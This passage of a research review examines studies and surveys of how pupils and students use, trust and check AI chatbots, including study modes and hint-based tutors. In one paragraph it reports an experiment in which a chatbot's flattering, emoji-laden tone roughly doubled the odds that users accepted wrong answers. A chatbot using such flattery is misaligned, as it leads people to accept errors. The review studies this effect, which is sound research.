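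Half of the students saw short prompts beside their notes. At the start, a prompt asked what qualities they wanted in Perplexity's answers. After Perplexity answered, another asked whether the answer contained anything unexpected. Later prompts asked what they didn't fully understand and which perspectives they might be missing, and the last one told them to write a summary. The instructions described the prompts as system-generated, but a researcher watching over Zoom sent them at suitable moments.

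Of the 20 students without prompts, 6 ended their search within ten minutes, and 4 of those 6 had sent only one query, the topic they had been given. Only 1 of the 20 students with prompts stopped that early. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring early acceptance directly, but with such small groups the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

Students with prompts also covered more topics (4.9 compared with 2.6), which is the most reliable result. More of them pursued an idea through follow-up questions (80% compared with 50%). Singh and colleagues report a p-value of 0.047 for this difference, but an exact test, which is better suited to small groups, gives about 0.10.

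In interviews, the students who had stopped early said the first answer had given them enough. One felt well informed about the topic because they often used AI tools. Another, who had received the prompts and still stopped early, saw no need to open a source because the answer was so general that it seemed unlikely to be misinformation. A vague answer makes few claims that could be false, so a reader who looks only for errors will find nothing wrong with it. The French pupils who accepted "tens of metres" may have reasoned the same way.

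Some of the effect may be due to obedience. Students knew that a researcher was observing them, and one prompt included an instruction to open the sources or ask follow-up questions if they didn't understand something. The study didn't test what they had learned or measure how confident they were in the answers.

Some students found that the prompts interrupted their writing, and ignored them. One student passed the request for a summary to Perplexity and then summarised its reply. Pupils who want to finish quickly would probably be even more likely to ignore such prompts.

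### Explaining, comparing and working from hints

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, built similar demands into a chatbot called Deep3. They compared three versions of it with an ordinary chatbot in a study of 85 participants aged 19 to 27, most of them university students. Each participant used one of the four chatbots to learn about an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins, and the order of the tasks varied between participants.

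One version of Deep3 answers a question and then asks users to explain the answer in their own words. It gives feedback and may ask them to try again. Another version presents counterarguments and plausible wrong alternatives, and asks users how these differ from its answer. The third version gives hints and ignores direct requests for the solution, which users can get only by pressing a button after some interaction.

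Hints had the clearest effect. On the puzzle, people with the ordinary chatbot scored 1.4 out of 4 for understanding, while those with hints scored roughly 2, about 45% higher, and sent considerably more messages. People using the other two versions scored higher than those with the ordinary chatbot on both tasks, but those differences could be due to chance.

People who had to explain the concept judged their understanding most realistically. Those who used the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5 (91% of the way up the scale) but earned 63% of the available marks. Those who had to explain the concept rated themselves at 4.32 (83% of the way up) and earned 79% of the marks. The gap between self-rating and marks was therefore 4 points instead of 28, mostly because they scored higher rather than because they felt less sure. This comparison is rough, since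 a self-rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular mark, but the result fits the research on the illusion of explanatory depth.

People didn't report a reliably higher workload with any version of Deep3, and they trusted all four chatbots about equally. The effect on time is less clear. Eleftheriou and colleagues write that people who had to explain the concept finished sooner than those with the ordinary chatbot. But their test result is positive, which for their other measures means a higher value than with the ordinary chatbot, so these people may have taken longer.

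Users skipped much of the extra work when they could. The chatbot version with counterarguments offered them about 2.5 short quizzes per task, and they answered 0.8 on average.

The experiment also changed several things at once. The ordinary chatbot gave one long, complete answer, while the Deep3 versions usually wrote one or two paragraphs and offered summaries and quizzes. Some people may have learned more just because they had less to read.

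### Study modes in commercial chatbots

Since the summer of 2025, pupils have been able to use something like GPT Tutor without their school having to build it. ChatGPT's study mode and Google Gemini's Guided Learning both ask questions and explain things in steps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode*, study mode at launch was the ordinary model with special instructions, and it could behave inconsistently from one conversation to the next. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that even the team behind ChatGPT agrees that the standard version tends to just give answers.

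*Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* noted in October 2025 that nobody had systematically evaluated these modes in live classrooms. The largest trial since then comes from one of the companies. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned 24 of 48 mathematics classes to use Guided Learning in about half of their lessons for eight weeks, while the others had ordinary lessons.

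Pupils in the Guided Learning classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more on a mathematics test, which is like moving a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% range is 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public database of economics experiments, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel, presumably those who took both tests. According to the entry, dropping out was not linked to which group a pupil was in.

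Pupils who were already good at mathematics benefited more. A pupil who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06, if the reported trend holds across the whole range. Weaker pupils may find it harder to answer a chatbot's questions or to read its explanations.

In this trial, only 5% of the conversations were mainly attempts to get direct answers, and Gemini gave a direct solution in 2% of its messages. This is very different from the Turkish pupils' use of GPT Base, but the difference can't all be attributed to Guided Learning, because teachers had prepared the opening questions, pupils worked in pairs, and the class discussed the results afterwards. No class used ordinary Gemini, so the trial can't separate the effect of Guided Learning from that of a well-planned lesson with a chatbot.

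The other company trials don't settle this either. For *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the learning platform Eedi recruited 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15 and randomly assigned them either pre-written hints or a tutoring conversation. This helps show whether a conversation is better than a fixed hint, but not whether pupils question answers more than they would with an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes a randomised study of this style of teaching with more than 300 college students. The company called the early results encouraging but was still analysing the data.

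No independent trial seems to have compared a study mode with the ordinary version of the same chatbot among school pupils. The Turkish trial remains the best substitute, although it used a purpose-built tutor and a much older model.

### An ordinary chatbot in the next tab

A pupil who finds hints tiresome can open an ordinary chatbot and ask for the answer. Furze (2025) points out in *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode* that users can turn study mode off at any point in a conversation, so they don't even need to open another tab.

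The experiments provide little evidence on how many pupils would look elsewhere for answers, because they mostly prevented it. In the Turkish classrooms, pupils could not use other websites, and staff watched to make sure they didn't. Singh and colleagues told students not to search anywhere else. In Sierra Leone, pupils shared a device with a classmate during a lesson led by their teacher.

Pupils pasted in the problem or asked for the answer in 37% of their opening messages during the first lesson with GPT Tutor. Pasting fell from 31% to 13% by the fourth lesson, as pupils learned that it didn't help. At home, some would presumably have learned to look for answers elsewhere.

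The typical participant with the hint version of Deep3 never pressed the button for the full solution. People may be more patient with hints than teachers fear, at least for ten or fifteen minutes. But the participants were adult volunteers sharing their screens with a researcher, and they had no homework to hand in.

Pupils are probably more tempted now than during the Turkish trial to switch from a tutor that gives hints to an ordinary chatbot. In the trial, GPT Tutor's users earned higher practice marks than GPT Base's, largely because GPT Base got about half of the problems wrong, so even a pupil who cared only about marks had a good reason to stay with the tutor. A current chatbot would solve nearly all of those problems, and a pupil who wanted full marks for homework could get them faster by copying its answers. A pupil preparing for an exam has more reason to put up with hints.

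FutureEd, an American education think tank, reports on *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026. One of its researchers fears that students are surrendering their thinking to AI in writing and science as well as in mathematical word problems. Evidence that students use AI to get answers makes it more plausible that they leave a study mode to do so, but doesn't show that they do. To find out, researchers would have to give students both kinds of chatbot for homework and record which one they open and when they switch.

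## Surveys of trust and checking, and whether trust predicts acceptance

Hardly anyone has recorded what teenagers do with chatbots at home, so most of the evidence comes from asking them. Surveys can reach thousands of pupils, but the results depend on what pupils remember, what they are willing to admit and how they understand the questions. In one British survey, many pupils said they didn't trust AI's answers at all, yet even more said they never checked them.

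### Low trust and little checking in Bradford

Yap and colleagues carried out that survey in the 2024/25 school year at three schools in Bradford, a city in northern England, and published it in August 2026. The 1,443 participants were 12 to 15 years old. They completed the phrase "When I use AI, I …" by saying how far they trusted the answers and how often they verified them:

| Trust the answers | | Verify the answers | |
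|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely | 4.1% | Almost always | 9.0% |
| Somewhat | 20.2% | Sometimes | 17.7% |
| Undecided | 22.6% | Every once in a while | 13.3% |
| Not really | 13.7% | Rarely | 12.4% |
| Not at all | 39.4% | Never | 47.5% |

Boys reported trusting the answers more than girls did but also checking them more, which we wouldn't expect if trust simply made people careless. About 31% of boys and 19% of girls trusted the answers at least somewhat, while 41% of boys and 53% of girls never verified them.

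But the figures seem to include pupils who never use AI. Yap and colleagues give percentages without the number of answers, but only certain numbers of answers can produce those percentages. In Year 8 (ages 12 and 13), for example, the percentages for trust match 80 answers exactly, although 432 pupils took part. Across all three years, this method gives about 563 answers on trust, 547 on checking and 596 on use. Of the 596 pupils who answered on use, 158 never used AI for any of the purposes listed, which leaves 438 users. At least 125 of the answers on trust therefore came from pupils who don't use AI, unless some pupils answered the question on trust but skipped those on use.

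A pupil who never uses AI can truthfully say that they never verify its answers. If all 158 non-users answered both questions and chose the lowest option each time, 16% of users had no trust at all and 26% never checked. If no non-user chose the lowest option, the figures for users would be 55% and 67%. The lower figures are probably closer to the truth, because a non-user would be unlikely to claim to verify AI's answers. Even on the lower figures, boys who use AI would check more than girls who do, with roughly 22% of boys and 34% of girls never checking.

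Yap and colleagues report the questions on trust and checking separately, so the survey also doesn't show that the same pupils distrusted the answers and left them unchecked. About 222 pupils had no trust and 260 never checked, and in principle these could be entirely different pupils.

Including non-users can hide a link between trust and checking. Suppose a quarter of pupils never use AI and choose the lowest option for both questions. Among the users, half trust the answers and half check them, and those who trust the answers are less likely to check them, with a correlation of −0.25. The correlation across all pupils is then exactly zero. Researchers testing for this link therefore have to leave non-users out.

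The results may not apply far beyond these three schools. Of the pupils, 88% lived in the most deprived fifth of English neighbourhoods and 72% were of Pakistani heritage. Yap and colleagues warn against treating the pupils as typical of Bradford, let alone England.

### Trust among pupils in Shanghai

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, excluded non-users. They analysed 152 questionnaires (153 according to the paper's introduction) from pupils at one junior high school and two high schools in Shanghai, who were 16 on average. They measured trust with the 12-statement Human-Computer Trust Scale, which also covers risk and whether the chatbot acts in the user's interest.

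The teenagers' average trust score was 36.2 on a scale from 12 to 60, almost exactly the midpoint of 36, which doesn't support Qiu and colleagues' description of their trust as relatively high. As in Bradford, boys were more trusting (39.1) than girls (34.5).

The impression of high trust comes mainly from interviews with 15 of the pupils, aged 16 to 19. One said that if she was unsure about a multiple-choice question, picked B and the chatbot then gave D as the answer, she would definitely believe the chatbot. This isn't necessarily over-reliance, since a chatbot's answer may well be better than a guess. Her example also shows how pupils can trust an answer about schoolwork while giving the technology an average score for risk and benevolence.

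The interviewees trusted chatbots without believing that they are always right. Fourteen of the 15 had received unsatisfactory answers, including invented references, but they rarely gave up on the chatbot. Many blamed their own prompts and tried to improve them. One said that after repeated wrong answers she would open a new chat and rephrase the question. Pupils like her do reject some first answers, but only when they notice a mistake.

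Qiu and colleagues also conclude that teenagers overestimate their AI literacy. Most interviewees said they understood AI fairly well, but when asked how it works, they could only name things it does, such as chatting or answering questions. They probably overestimated their technical knowledge, but someone can judge a chatbot's answer about history without knowing how a language model works. The researchers didn't test whether the teenagers could judge answers in this way.

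On the questionnaire, pupils' ratings of their own AI literacy were only weakly correlated with their trust (0.10, which could easily be chance). Neither the questionnaire nor the interviews measured how often pupils checked answers, so the study can't show whether the more trusting pupils checked less.

### Copying and checking in larger surveys

The largest survey with questions on checking comes from the National Literacy Trust, a British charity. In early 2025, 42.8% of 13- to 18-year-olds who used AI said they checked its outputs because they could be wrong, 48.9% said they usually added their own thoughts, and 25.1% admitted to "just" copying for homework.

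Some of the other 57% may still check sometimes. In the previous year's survey, about 40% said they checked, but the National Literacy Trust's *Young people's use of AI to support literacy in 2025* (2025) reports that only one in five said they did not. The rest presumably gave an answer in between. The Bradford figures may also be closer to these than they look. If all the non-users there said "never", about 38% of the users checked at least sometimes.

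Checking AI answers and copying them both became slightly more common between 2024 and 2025. The Bookseller's *Surge in young people's use of generative AI prompts concerns about literacy* gives the 2024 figures as 39.9% for checking and 20.9% for usually copying what the AI "tells them". Perhaps some young people became more careful while others became less so. One person can also do both, for instance by checking an answer and then copying it word for word.

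In the American survey by Common Sense Media, 25% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork sometimes get an answer and use it "as-is". This is almost the same as the British figure for copying, but British respondents reported what they usually do, whereas the Americans ticked every way in which they use AI, so a pupil who had copied only one answer could be included in the 25%. Habitual copying may therefore be rarer in the United States than the similar percentages suggest.

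In a survey by Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, 40% of AI users aged 13 to 17 said they would trust an AI-generated news article at least as much as one written by a human, and 43% said they would trust it less. The 40% isn't the share who trust AI, because it includes teenagers who trust neither kind of article. News also differs from homework, where the correct answer seldom depends on who gives it.

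Ofcom tested whether teenagers could pick out an AI-generated image. Just over half (52%) felt confident that they could recognise AI-generated content, but a quarter of this confident group failed the test, so some were evidently overconfident. However, spotting a fake picture is a different skill from noticing that an answer about rock layers is too vague.

The main results differ in what they measure and whom they cover:

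| Survey | Whom the percentage covers | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yap and colleagues, 2024/25 | Pupils aged 12–15, apparently including non-users | Never verify the answers | 47.5% |
| National Literacy Trust, early 2025 | AI users aged 13–18 | Check outputs because they could be wrong | 42.8% |
| National Literacy Trust, early 2025 | AI users aged 13–18 | Just copy for homework | 25.1% |
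| Common Sense Media, April–May 2026 | Users of AI for schoolwork aged 13–17 | Get an answer and use it as it is | 25% |
| Ofcom, published May 2026 | AI users aged 13–17 | Would trust an AI-written news article at least as much as a human one | 40% |

Percentages of users are hard to convert into percentages of all teenagers because survey estimates of how many young people use AI vary widely. The National Education Union's *Surveys show extraordinary scale of young people's use of AI tools* gives a figure of 97%, from a November 2025 poll of 2,018 children aged 8 to 17 described in Nominet's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Report* (2026). Ofcom found 56% for the same ages, according to the technology news site DIGIT. If a quarter of users copied answers, that would be 24% of all children by the first figure and 14% by the second.

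Survey figures on homework show similar gaps. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports that 51% of 2,087 British teenagers had used AI for homework or coursework, up from 29% in 2023. Oxford University Press found that only 24% regularly seek out AI tools for homework, and that 34% use them for homework only if a teacher suggests it. These results are compatible because many pupils have tried AI for homework without making a habit of it.

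Surveys also do not clearly show that teenagers generally prefer chatbots to web search. When they are stuck, more American teenagers turn first to an internet search than to an AI tool, though some of those searches now also end with an AI answer.

### An experiment on trust and checking

None of these surveys shows whether teenagers who trust chatbots more also check them less. The best evidence for such a link comes from adults. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people aged 19 to 78 six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 showed its answer and sources beside each question. Three of its six answers were wrong.

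Participants could send the chatbot more messages, press a button that opened Google results, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the websites they opened, so the researchers didn't have to rely on participants' memory. At the end, participants rated four statements about their trust in chatbots.

Checking was mostly habitual. Of the 199 people, 82 opened an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 for none. They checked wrong answers no more often than right ones, so most evidently weren't reacting to anything suspicious in a particular answer.

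People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check elsewhere. A rough conversion of the researchers' statistical model suggests that people whose trust was one standard deviation below average opened an ordinary website for about three quarters of the questions, while those one standard deviation above average did so for a little over a third. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it."

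More trusting people also agreed more often with wrong answers. For someone who would otherwise have a 50% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer, one standard deviation more trust was associated with a chance of about 67%. But more trusting people accepted more right answers too, and trust did not reliably predict how many of the six questions a person got right. If the chatbot had been right nine times out of ten, the more trusting people would probably have done better.

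Trusting participants were more likely to send the chatbot another message. Yazan and colleagues regard checking a chatbot's answer with the same chatbot as over-reliance, because it may repeat its mistake. Yet participants were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than they usually did. This chatbot could search the web, so a second question could turn up better sources. Asking again is in principle weaker than checking elsewhere, but it still differs from accepting the first answer.

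The researchers also varied the chatbot's tone. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw answers that opened with "Amazing question!" and contained emojis. The others saw the same information in neutral language. The friendly tone didn't change how often people checked but roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the friendly tone's effect on acceptance of wrong answers, because its effect on right ones narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). But the two effects were almost the same size, so the tone apparently made people readier to accept any answer, with little sign that it made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The effect remained when the researchers took people's trust into account, which means a chatbot's manner may influence acceptance even among people who say they don't trust chatbots.

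Teenagers may not behave the same way, because the participants were 46 on average and the questions were deliberately confusing, with sources that contradicted each other. Younger people may not be the most trusting, either. In an experiment with 1,485 American adults, 18- to 26-year-olds trusted a simulated chatbot less than older groups did (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026, *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*).

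### Checking without distrust, and distrust without checking

Other studies find little connection between trust and checking. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, most of them students and more than half aged 18 to 24. Participants rated how far they agreed with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01.

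Two thirds of these respondents said they double-checked answers, although only 16% said they distrusted them. Pyae argues that checking has become routine for frequent users. This fits the experiment, in which many people checked every answer, right or wrong. But the survey relied on self-reports, and people tend to describe themselves as careful. The French school studies recorded pupils' behaviour, and neither reported a reliable link between that behaviour and trust.

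People may also use a chatbot often without trusting it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students while the students compared explanations by people and by AI. The students trusted teaching assistants more, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They went to AI instead, although they knew it made mistakes, because it was available at any hour and wouldn't judge them.

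The pattern is similar among Bradford's youngest pupils, in Year 8, who were the most likely to have no trust in AI's answers (48%) but also the most likely to use AI every day (35%). Only about 80 answers came from this year group, so both figures are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

Pal and colleagues call this behaviour high reliance on AI with low trust, but by reliance they mean turning to AI for help. Students can do this often or rarely, whether or not they check the answers. The interviews help explain why a pupil who distrusts a chatbot would still use it, but they give less evidence about why the pupil would accept its first answer.

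### Why a distrustful pupil might not check

The simple stopping rule, q × r × V > c, shows how this could happen. Trust affects only q, the pupil's estimate of the chance that the answer is inadequate. The decision also depends on the chance that more searching would repair the answer (r), the value of a good answer in minutes (V) and the minutes more searching would take (c). The table uses invented numbers to show how high q must be before checking is worthwhile.

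| Situation | r | V | c | Checking is worthwhile if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A problem that matters, with an easy check | 0.6 | 10 | 1 | 17% |
| Homework that hardly matters | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 83% |
| A check that takes five minutes | 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 83% |
| A pupil who doesn't know how to check | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | Never worthwhile |

A trusting pupil might expect 10% of answers to be inadequate, and a distrustful one 50%. In the first situation only the distrustful pupil checks, and in the other three neither does. Trust could therefore affect checking a great deal on an important assignment and hardly at all on everyday homework, and a survey question about checking in general would combine the two cases.

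In the first French study, pupils often rated an answer as useless and moved on, probably partly because the stakes were low and they were under time pressure. More distrust would hardly have helped, because they had already rejected the answer.

Many pupils may also not know how to check. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 26% of American teenagers said a teacher had ever discussed how to tell whether information from AI is accurate or trustworthy. Yap and colleagues suggest that the lack of checking in Bradford reflects a gap in teaching about AI.

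But better knowledge doesn't always lead to more checking. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI terms didn't check more often, but they did choose the right answer more often when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at weighing what they found. The lesson in the American summer course also hardly changed what pupils did when checking took a lot of work. The effort of checking therefore seems at least as important as knowing what to do.

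Some pupils who distrust chatbots may have nothing to check, because they ignore the chatbot's answer and do the homework alone, or use it only for ideas. Among the Bradford pupils, 32% used AI at least weekly to check their own work. A pupil who solves a problem first and then gets a different answer from the chatbot can compare the two, but may still say that they never "verify" what the chatbot writes.

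### Weak measures and small samples

Poor questionnaires can make a real link disappear. When people answer carelessly or understand a statement in different ways, their scores contain random error, which pulls correlations towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust score × reliability of checking score)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If both scores have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of −0.3 will appear as −0.15. A study would need about 350 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small. That is more than twice as many as in Pyae's survey and three times as many as in the French workshop study.

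Pyae measured trust and checking with one statement each, so random error could be considerable. The result also depends on five respondents who chose the same number for all ten rated statements. Such answers make people seem to trust and check to the same degree, which pushes the correlation upwards. When Pyae left these respondents out, the correlation changed from 0.01 to −0.12. This is still not statistically significant, but the 95% range is −0.28 to 0.04, so there could be a modest link in the expected direction, with less checking among people who trust more.

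Some of the statements meant to measure trust in the French studies' questionnaire are also about something other than trust. These null results are therefore good evidence against using such questionnaires to identify pupils who need help, but weak evidence that trust doesn't matter.

### What correlations cannot show about cause

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that trust makes people stop checking. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude participants already had before the study, but they measured it after the six questions. By then, participants who checked the answers could have discovered that half were wrong. Checking may therefore have lowered their trust, while people who never checked may have kept theirs because they hadn't seen the mistakes. Measuring trust before the first question would rule this out.

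Checking can also increase trust. A pupil who looks up ten answers and finds nine correct has good reason to trust the chatbot more than before. If some pupils trust chatbots because they have checked their answers, while others trust them and never check, a survey can show little overall relationship between trust and checking.

Other differences between people may affect both trust and checking. The Bradford boys used AI more often than the girls, and frequent users have more chances to become comfortable with its answers and to check one. Pupils who know a subject well may trust a chatbot less because they see its mistakes, and may also need fewer outside sources to catch them. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they have measured them.

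An experiment could test the effect of trust directly. Researchers could randomly split pupils into two groups, then tell one group of ten similar questions the chatbot had answered well and the other of ten on which it had often failed. Both reports could be true if the researchers selected the examples, and they would explain the selection afterwards. Everyone would then receive the same new answers, some good and some poor, and the researchers would record who checked, who asked again and who stopped. The experiment with the friendly chatbot comes closest, but it varied tone, which can affect people in ways other than through trust.

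The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces larger randomised trials in English schools for spring and summer 2027. One of them, led by the University of Leeds in up to 20 schools, will compare how Year 9 pupils (ages 13 and 14) learn biology with and without AI tools, and will examine how well they judge when to hand a task over to AI. This trial could show whether pupils rely on AI at the right moments, but the researchers would also have to measure trust beforehand or vary it at random to find out whether trust is the reason.
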